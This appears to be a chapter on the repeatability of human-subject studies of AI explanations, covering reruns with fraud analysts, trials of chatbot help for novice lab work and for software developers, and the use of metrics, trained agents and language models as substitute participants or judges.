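The second experiment makes it unlikely that engineering training explains the original result. Neither experiment can separate the effects of the decade, the country, the language and the software, because all of them changed together. To test Lee's explanation, researchers could run the same plant today with people who have little experience of automation and people who have a lot. If trust began with faith in the first group and with dependability in the second, the original finding would look limited to its time. There is good reason to doubt that trust in machines generally begins with faith, but Lee's experiments are too small to establish that it begins with dependability.

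### Two studies of the same fraud analysts

One team in explanation research deliberately changed an experiment to make it more realistic. In the original, *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), three professional fraud analysts reviewed real payments to an online retailer. A model gave each payment a risk score, and the analysts reviewed payments with scores too low to reject automatically but too high to approve. They worked first with the payment details alone, then with the score as well, and finally with an explanation too. Each explanation came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter and listed the six features that had most raised or lowered the score.

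The analysts were less accurate with the score than without it, and explanations seemed to recover much of the loss. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, then repeated the study with the same three analysts, the same retailer and the same explanation methods, using payments that each analyst had not seen before. They made several changes:

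- Fraud made up 15% of the payments, as it did in the analysts' real work. In the first study, it made up half.
- Analysts could pass a suspicious payment to a senior colleague as well as approve or reject it.
- The main measure was lost revenue instead of accuracy.
- Two placebo conditions showed explanations made of randomly chosen features or irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address.
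- Each condition had 500 payments, up from 200 or 300.

| What analysts saw | Accuracy, first study | Accuracy, rerun | Seconds per decision, first study | Seconds per decision, rerun | Revenue lost, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details | 62.0% | 76.6% | 59.5 | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 44.6 | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 50.3 | 57.7 | 11.6% |
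| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 43.0 | 65.6 | 10.0% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 45.7 | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| With random features | – | 82.7% | – | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant features | – | 81.2% | – | 62.2 | 9.7% |

In the rerun, the score made analysts faster and more accurate, although it did not significantly reduce lost revenue. Explanations brought no further improvement and slowed the analysts down. The placebos did about as well as the real explanations. Analysts still reported being certain of more of their decisions with real explanations, at 27% to 36%, compared with 24% when they saw only the score.

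Lost revenue is a better measure than accuracy here because the two kinds of mistake have very different costs. After consulting the analysts, Amarasinghe and colleagues counted approving a fraudulent $100 order as a loss of $300, to cover penalties and the risk of attracting more fraud. They counted rejecting a genuine $100 order as a loss of $80, because some customers pay another way or come back later. An analyst who approved everything would have been right on 85% of payments, a higher accuracy than in any condition of the rerun. But if fraudulent and genuine orders had the same average value, that analyst would have lost about 13% of the possible revenue, a larger share than in any condition.

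### How far the two studies disagree

The two studies' results on explanations differ less than their conclusions suggest. In the first study, Jesus and colleagues found no significant difference between any explanation and the score alone, although Amarasinghe and colleagues write that it found a significant gain in accuracy. If every decision counts as independent, adding SHAP to the score raised accuracy by 8.7 percentage points in the first study, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 18. In the rerun, the change was −0.3 points, with an interval from about −5 to 4.5. A true gain of three points would be compatible with both intervals.

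The two studies' results differ more for the score, which lowered accuracy by 11 points in the first study and raised it by almost 6 in the rerun. Chance in the selection of payments is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the fraud rate explains it, because analysts used to seeing little fraud would approve too many payments in a sample where half were fraudulent.

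The fraud rate can change how the conditions rank even if the analysts behave the same way. Suppose they had caught the same share of frauds and rejected the same share of genuine payments as in the first study, but only 15% of payments were fraudulent. Their accuracy would have been about 77% with the details alone, 72% with the score, and 78% to 80% with explanations. Explanations would have beaten the payment details, which came first in the original sample, but the score alone would still have come last. The fraud rate therefore does not explain the reversal unless it also changed how the analysts used the score.

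Other changes may have contributed. The analysts had already taken part in one study, so they had more practice with the score. In both studies, they saw the conditions in a fixed order, so any effect of practice can't be separated from the effects of the score and the explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that analysts gradually learned to ignore the explanations. To find out which change mattered, researchers would have to vary each one separately, for example by giving some analysts a sample with 15% fraud and others a sample with 50%, while keeping everything else the same.

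Both studies used the same analysts, so differences in who was recruited can't explain the different results. For the same reason, the rerun provides little evidence about whether other analysts would respond the same way. It is better evidence about these analysts' real work than the first study, because the payments and the consequences of mistakes were closer to what they normally face.

### Repeating a trial when the AI has changed

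Amarasinghe and colleagues could use the same fraud model as before, but researchers who study current AI systems often can't reuse the same model. Two recent trials show this difficulty. Both tested whether people benefit from AI assistance rather than from explanations, but a study of explanations for the same systems would face the same problems.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help beginners with laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet alone or the internet and chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Participants worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

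Of the people with chatbots, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. The chatbot group did better at growing cells (69% against 55%), but the difference was not quite significant. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that chatbots multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 2.6. This is consistent with either a modest harm or a large benefit.

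A direct replication would have to offer the same chatbots, but the selection changed during the original trial. The researchers added new models as companies released them, including GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. The models also ran without the safety filters that normally block some requests, so another team would need the same special access.

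The users change too. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training in chatbot use so that both groups started with some common knowledge. They expect beginners to become better at getting useful help as they gain experience with chatbots. If a later trial with newer models found a large benefit, the cause could be better models or more skilled users, and the result would not show that the 2025 trial was wrong.

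The trial would be expensive to repeat even with identical models. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group to complete the core tasks, but only 6.6% did. By the formula used earlier for accuracy, detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 320 people per group, four times as many as they had, and each person would need a place in a laboratory for eight weeks.

### Developers who did not want to work without AI

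METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, has tried to repeat one of its own trials. In the first trial, as Willison describes on his blog, 16 experienced software developers worked on tasks from their own projects. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

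METR (2026) reports that it began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (the interval runs from 38% less to 9% more). The new developers took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). The returning developers' interval overlaps with the one from the first trial, despite the apparent reversal. METR thinks the new data are only very weak evidence of how much AI's effect has changed.

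The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Among those who did, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

When developers hold back tasks from a trial, the measured benefit of AI can be too small. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for three of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI would save 15% of the total time. If the developer submits only one of those three tasks along with the other seven, the measured saving will be about 6%. Random assignment does not correct this, because the withheld tasks are never assigned.

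METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people. Developers who ran several AI programs at once found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited. METR therefore believes its estimates probably understate the benefit. Interviews with the developers support that view, although METR's earlier trial had shown that developers' estimates of time saved can be unreliable.

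Because of these problems, a procedure that worked in early 2025 no longer measured the same thing a few months later, even though METR repeated much of it. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, which might persuade more people to accept working without AI. It could also give everyone fixed tasks so that developers couldn't hold any back, but the tasks would then be less like their normal work. Assigning each developer to use AI for every task or for none would make them less selective about which tasks they submit, but more developers might refuse to take part.

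### What makes a study repeatable

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties when participants all judge a fixed set of cases, because they can save the model's prediction and explanation for each one. Another team can then show the saved copies to new people, even if the model no longer exists. A team could repeat the fraud experiments this way, since the analysts only read scores and explanations and did not query the model. An outside team would still need permission to use the retailer's data.

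Saved answers are much less useful when people hold their own conversations with a system. In the biology trial, people with chatbots wrote an average of 23 prompts a day, and new participants would ask different things. To repeat such a trial directly, researchers need to keep a working copy of the model, which they can do only if its developer lets them. Even without the model, they can reanalyze saved conversations. Hong and colleagues used the conversations from their trial to investigate why chatbots had not helped more with one task, and found that the models often recommended the wrong materials.

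Researchers should also share the program participants use, with its settings, instructions and questionnaires. With Muir and Moray's original software, Lee would have known the pump's starting rate. Sharing the data lets others check the analysis without recruiting anyone. METR released the data from both of its trials. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) examines whether, in the second trial, AI saved more time for some developers and tasks than for others.

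Preregistration makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis after seeing the results. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the trial started and their statistical plan before they knew who had used chatbots. They later changed some thresholds for success, including one after the trial had ended, but always before they knew which participants were in which group. In a replication, researchers can also state beforehand how small an effect would have to be to count against the original claim. Otherwise, two teams can look at the same gain of three percentage points and disagree about whether the replication succeeded.

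Running the same study at several sites can show whether a result depends on the place. Hong and colleagues recruited everyone from the Boston area and used one laboratory, so their study could not show this. If researchers ran the same pasteurizer experiment in Canada and Japan in the same year, they could separate national differences from changes over time, which Lee could not do. Several sites can also recruit more specialists than one site can, which would help in studies of radiologists or nuclear operators.

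When the AI system keeps changing, a new trial could include an old model alongside the latest one. If people do better with the old model than the original participants did, either the users or the setting changed, or the difference is due to chance. If people in the new trial do better with the new model than with the old one, the improvement comes from the model, provided the researchers assigned people to the two models at random.

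## Replacing participants with metrics and simulated users

Participants are the most expensive part of these experiments and the hardest part to repeat, so researchers have tried three ways to test explanations without them. Each depends on an assumption about people.

A researcher can compute a property of the explanation, as in functionally-grounded evaluation, and assume that explanations with better scores help people more. A researcher can also train an algorithm to do the participants' task with the explanation, assuming that people will find the same information in it as the algorithm does. A third option is to have a language model take a participant's place or judge the explanation. This assumes that the model responds to explanations as people do, or at least ranks explanations in the same order.

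### Whether computed properties predict usefulness

For heatmaps, researchers most often measure faithfulness, or how well the heatmap picks out what the model used. In one common test, a program deletes the pixels the heatmap marks as most important, a few at a time, and records how fast the model's score for its answer falls. A steep fall means the model needed those pixels.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) tested whether faithful heatmaps are also useful. The researchers collected data from 1,150 online workers and analysed 723 after screening. In each of three rounds, with different images each time, participants studied five images with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. Most groups also saw heatmaps on the images they studied, but nobody saw them on the test images. The researchers divided each group's accuracy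 by that of participants who saw no heatmaps, so a score above 1 means the heatmaps helped.

In the first of three scenarios, a model told huskies from wolves from the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a model sorted leaves from two plant families that laypeople can't tell apart by shape. In the third, a model often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Half the predictions about huskies, wolves and foxes were wrong, so people could not succeed just by recognizing the animal. An asterisk marks heatmaps that were significantly better than no heatmap.

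| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Placebo (visually striking regions) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

GradCAM raised average accuracy on huskies and wolves from 62% to 82%, but no heatmap helped with foxes. Faithfulness did not predict which heatmaps helped. The heatmaps for foxes were about as faithful as the others, and where heatmaps helped, the least useful methods were among the most faithful, so a researcher who had used faithfulness to choose a heatmap would have chosen badly. With only six methods per scenario, though, an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.8, so the experiment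 can't rule out that faithfulness matters.

Colin and colleagues' results fitted better with how similar the highlighted regions looked in the two classes. The more alike the regions looked, the less the heatmaps helped. If heatmaps highlight the ears of both kinds of fox, people learn that the model used the ears but not which features of the ears mattered. The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and it rests on three pairs of classes, so it needs testing on new pairs.

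*Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2021) compared people and a model on the same images. It used a method from psychophysics, which measures how perception changes with a physical stimulus. Three explanation methods ranked the pixels in photographs of faces by their importance to a model that recognizes emotions. The researchers then showed people only the top-ranked pixels, between 5% and 60% of each image. Each of 62 online workers judged 300 images, answering that the face was happy, that it was angry, or that they could not tell.

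People did best with the pixels chosen by guided backpropagation, next best with layerwise relevance propagation, and worst with the plain gradient. The differences were largest when about 15% of the pixels were visible. According to *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019), an earlier report of the experiment, people who saw between 6% and 15% of the pixels were almost twice as ready to name an emotion with guided backpropagation as with the plain gradient. When the model classified the same partly hidden faces, no method was consistently best, and the plain gradient sometimes did best.

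Biessmann and Refiano conclude that tests without people do not represent what matters to people. But their participants had to recognize an emotion, not work out what the model had used. A method that outlined the eyes and mouth would help people recognize the emotion even if the model ignored both features. Tests without people could therefore be a fair measure of faithfulness but a poor guide to how much an explanation helps people.

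### Training an algorithm to do the task

The Carnegie Mellon group that had tested explanations on fraud analysts also developed a way to choose which explanations to test. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, train a second model, which they call an agent, to answer the questions that participants would get. The procedure has four steps:

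1. Train the model that needs explaining, choose a question about it, and compute the right answer for many cases.
2. For each explanation method, pair the right answers with what a participant would see, such as the details of the case and the explanation.
3. Train a separate agent on some of these pairs for each method, and another on pairs without an explanation.
4. Test every agent on new cases and rank the methods by the agents' accuracy.

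The researchers tried this on three tasks. In forward simulation, the agent predicts the model's output. In the counterfactual task, it sees a case and the model's prediction, and says whether the prediction would rise if one feature increased. In the data-bug task, it says whether the model was trained on data in which the ages of some high earners had been replaced with the average age. For the last two tasks, they used many models so that an agent could not succeed by memorizing one.

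The human results on forward simulation come from an earlier experiment by Hase and Bansal. Each of the other tasks had 80 newly recruited online workers, 20 per condition, who answered 15 practice questions with feedback and then 15 test questions. In the table, LIME and SHAP are the methods described earlier. Anchors gives a rule that is enough to determine the prediction, and a GAM is a model that adds up a separate effect for each feature.

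| Task | What the agent or person saw | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 100% | 81.9% (± 8.8) |
| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% (± 8.5) |
| | No explanation | 88.7% | 70.7% (± 6.9) |
| Counterfactual | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% (± 12.4) |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% (± 6.1) |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% (± 7.2) |
| | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% (± 5.6) |
| Data bug | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% (± 11.5) |
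| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% (± 7.2) |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% (± 5.4) |
| | Prediction only | 67.3% | 40.7% (± 5.2) |

The agents identified the explanations that helped people most on all three tasks. A single ranking for all tasks could not have identified them, because LIME was the best on the counterfactual task and SHAP was much better than LIME at revealing the data bug. But small differences in the agents' results did not match those in people's results. On the counterfactual task, agents did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, while people did slightly worse, and neither difference was reliable.

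The researchers also used the agents to help design the human experiment. With SHAP, the agents found the data bug only 63% of the time when they saw one case from each data set, but almost always when they saw 100 or more. The researchers therefore showed people 1,000 cases at once, summarized in scatter plots.

Chen, Johnson and colleagues say that their simulations should "inform, not replace" experiments with people. An agent's accuracy measures how much information an explanation contains, but does not predict how well people will do. On the counterfactual task, an agent needed four training examples to reach 93% accuracy with LIME. Many of the workers learned to use LIME, but others never did, even after 15 practice questions.

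Like the ideal decision-maker of Guo and colleagues, the agent overlooks nothing. A researcher who relied on the agent would therefore discard a heatmap that helps physicians only by drawing their attention to a sign they might have missed.

An agent can also score well in forward simulation without learning how the model works. LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one case, and the weights in that formula may reveal what the model predicted. An agent that reads the prediction off the weights gets a perfect score. Colin and colleagues hid the heatmaps during their tests to prevent this.

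### Language models as participants

Language models can read instructions and answer the same questions as participants, so researchers don't have to train a new agent for each task. *ConSim* (2025) used language models for forward simulation, to compare explanations that describe a model's behaviour in terms of concepts. It called the results an approximation that could justify later studies with people, and cited work by De Bona and colleagues, a single experiment in which language models tended to reach the same conclusions as people.

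In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) ran adapted versions of five human experiments on 14 language models. They measured each model's agreement with the people by rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the conditions in the same order and −1 if their orders are opposite.

| Task | Result with people | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to judge blood alcohol | Counterfactuals best, then causes, then no explanation | 0.71 |
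| Judging incomes with AI advice | Similar cases best, then no AI, then feature scores | 0.67 |
| Rating interest in a recommended film | Explanations based on similar viewers best | 0.76 |
| Improving a model by editing its data | Information on both data and model best, then data, then model | 0.57 |
| Considering advice after a refused loan | More willing to make smaller changes | 0.51 |

Three of these experiments had only three conditions, which can be ordered in six ways. Half of these orders have a correlation of 0.5 or more with the human order, so a language model that ordered the conditions at random would often seem to agree with people. An exact match is more informative, because random ordering would produce it only one time in six, or for about two of the 14 models. Eight models matched the human order exactly on blood alcohol, six on editing data and four on incomes. All three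 counts are higher than chance would predict, but language models learn from similar texts, so their results are not independent.

Kenny and colleagues explain that a language model could rank explanations correctly even if its scores are wrong, as long as its errors differ by less than the true scores do. In the blood alcohol task, people were right 63.6% of the time with counterfactual explanations and 61.4% with causal ones. If a language model scored 7 percentage points too high with counterfactual explanations and 10 too high with causal ones, it would get 70.6% and 71.4%, reversing the order. Language models are therefore least reliable for comparing explanations that help people by similar amounts, and most of the differences in human experiments have been small.

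The researchers tried a second version of the advice experiment, in which the task was to classify short biographies. The language models did so well without help that explanations could improve their answers only slightly.

Ranking explanations may be easier than predicting how often people will follow advice. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tested language models on the prediction task by comparing them with published results from 50 people. Participants had seen the start of an AI's answer, with a phrase such as "I'm certain it's", and chosen whether to use the answer or look it up themselves. On college mathematics, they relied on the AI 90% of the time when it sounded certain and 15% when it sounded unsure. One language model, Phi 3.5, relied on it 95% and 83% of the time. The smallest model never relied on it.

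The best simulated user's rates differed from the human rates by 22.5 percentage points on average. Its estimates of the differences between subjects, such as mathematics and law, were off by an average of 8.3 points, compared with 4.6 points for assuming that the subject made no difference. Asking Phi to play people with varied habits and knowledge brought its overall rates closer to the human ones but increased its errors on the differences between subjects.

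Wang and Hu tested only open models with up to 72 billion parameters, so their results may not apply to the strongest systems. They also had to guess which phrase had accompanied each question. But other comparisons have also found problems. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) compared GPT-4o with 30 people and found hints of bias and a lack of depth in its writing and judgement. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with real ones from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and concluded that the simulated users were unreliable. Its participants also differed in age and dialect, so a single simulated user probably could not have represented them all.

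Simulated participants don't need to resemble people as closely when they are used to find faults in the experiment, because their answers don't have to match the ones people would give. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) generates 50 of them with different backgrounds, and researchers read their reasoning to see whether they interpreted each question as intended. If several misread a question, the researchers can reword it before any person sees it.

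### Language models as judges

*XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-5.4 to rate explanations instead of using them. In each of four roles (developer, data scientist, manager and end user), the model scored explanations from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including clarity, faithfulness and actionability (how much the explanation would help someone take the right next step). The researchers collected 17,252 sets of ratings.

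As a check on GPT-5.4's ratings, 48 people recruited online rated explanations for one case, a telephone customer who might cancel. Four written explanations, each rated on eight qualities, gave 32 pairs of average scores. The correlation between the human and GPT-5.4 scores was 0.69.

That figure may be weak evidence that GPT-5.4 can tell a good explanation from a bad one. Across the whole study, it gave explanations an average of 5.7 for clarity and 2.9 for actionability. If people also rate explanations higher for clarity than for actionability, the two sets of scores will be correlated even if GPT-5.4 and people disagree about which explanation is best. When each quality was taken separately, the correlation ranged from 1 for simplicity to −0.89 for actionability, the quality closest to helping with a decision. None of these figures is reliable, because there were only four explanations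 per quality.

The faithfulness ratings are also doubtful. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues told GPT-5.4 which method had produced each explanation, and most of the variation in its faithfulness ratings was between methods. The ratings had almost no correlation (−0.13) with the results of a direct test that removed the features ranked as most important, similar to deleting pixels. GPT-5.4 may have been rating the reputation of methods such as SHAP.

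The comparison averaged over all four roles, so it did not test whether GPT-5.4 in the role of a manager gives the ratings that managers give. An earlier comparison of language-model judges with people, *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning* (2025), recruited 38 participants, mainly researchers and students. Even perfect agreement with people's ratings would not show that an explanation improves decisions, because people have been as satisfied with placebo explanations as with real ones.

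### What the substitutes save

Substitutes are most useful when a researcher has many explanations to choose from. Suppose 4 of 20 explanations would help people, and 80% of the helpful ones and 30% of the useless ones pass a test that uses a substitute. On average, about 3 helpful explanations and 5 useless ones will pass. The researcher can then test 8 explanations on people instead of 20, and will probably lose one helpful one. If the researcher skipped the human experiment and recommended all 8, about 5 of those recommendations would be wrong.

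Replacing laypeople saves little money. Colin and colleagues estimate that testing one more heatmap on people costs about $50 per scenario. Replacing radiologists or nuclear operators would save far more, but there is less evidence that substitutes work for experts. Only one of the five experiments that Kenny and colleagues repeated had used professionals. In that experiment, 70 health care workers edited a model's data. Two of the newest language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, put the conditions in nearly the opposite order to the workers.

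Collecting more responses from a language model gives a more precise estimate of what the model would do, but does not reduce the difference between the model and people. Kenny and colleagues found that 100 responses from a language model were enough to recover about 93% of the comparisons in its full results. The smallest model in the reliance study gave the same answer every time, so its results were perfectly stable but useless for predicting what people would do.

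Simulated experiments are easier to repeat than human ones if researchers use open models and keep copies of them. But Wang and Hu found that even with a saved copy, a simulated user's probability of relying on the AI for a single question could change by up to 21.5 percentage points, depending on which other questions the computer processed in the same batch. These changes nearly cancelled out when they averaged over many questions.

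### When the user is an AI agent

The objection that a machine may not respond as a person would does not apply when the intended user is a machine. In the sparse-autoencoder audit by Guo and colleagues, a language model took the place of a human judge and had a small gain from the features. For someone who plans to have that same model do the audits, that gain directly measures the features' value.

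Researchers already give AI agents the tools that people use to study models. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and asked it to explain circuits, which are groups of components inside a language model that carry out a task together. One circuit completes sentences in which one person gives something to another, by supplying the recipient's name. For each component, the agent proposed hypotheses, chose and ran about 14 experiments, and revised its hypotheses based on the results. In one type of experiment, it replaced the component's output on one sentence with its output on another.

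A second language model, GPT-5, compared the agent's explanations with those human experts had published for six circuits. The agent came close to the experts but usually did not match them fully. It also did no better than a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and answered in one step.

Haklay and colleagues then found reasons to distrust these scores. The published explanations were sometimes doubtful. Experts had described one component as attending to the previous word, but in a test on 150 texts it attended most to that word only 42% of the time. An agent that described the component correctly could therefore lose marks. Claude had also memorized at least one of the circuits. When the researchers asked Claude about the circuit that names the recipient, it listed the components and their jobs without running any experiments. It could also guess roughly how the components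 of another circuit worked.

The researchers mixed the agent's experimental results with scrambled ones to test whether it used the real results at all. Fully scrambled results work like a placebo explanation. Accuracy fell sharply once more than 70% of the results were scrambled, so memory alone can't explain the agent's performance. With less scrambling, accuracy hardly changed, either because the agent could still see the pattern or because it partly relied on memory.

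The researchers also proposed a score that needs no expert explanations. If two components do the same job, swapping them should barely change the model's output, so a good explanation should group components that can be swapped. For four of the five circuits they tested, groupings that scored better also agreed more with the experts' groupings. This is encouraging, but the researchers were validating the new score against the same kind of expert judgement they had questioned.

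Experiments on AI agents therefore need many of the same precautions as experiments on people. Researchers have to compare the agent's performance with and without the tool, on a task that leaves room to improve. They also have to make sure the agent can't have read the answers, for example by planting a new flaw in a model, as Sixt and colleagues did with their abstract animals. The result applies to the agent they tested, and a newer one might need the tool less or use it better. If a person has to decide what to do about the agent's findings, only an experiment with people can show whether the agent's report helps them decide.
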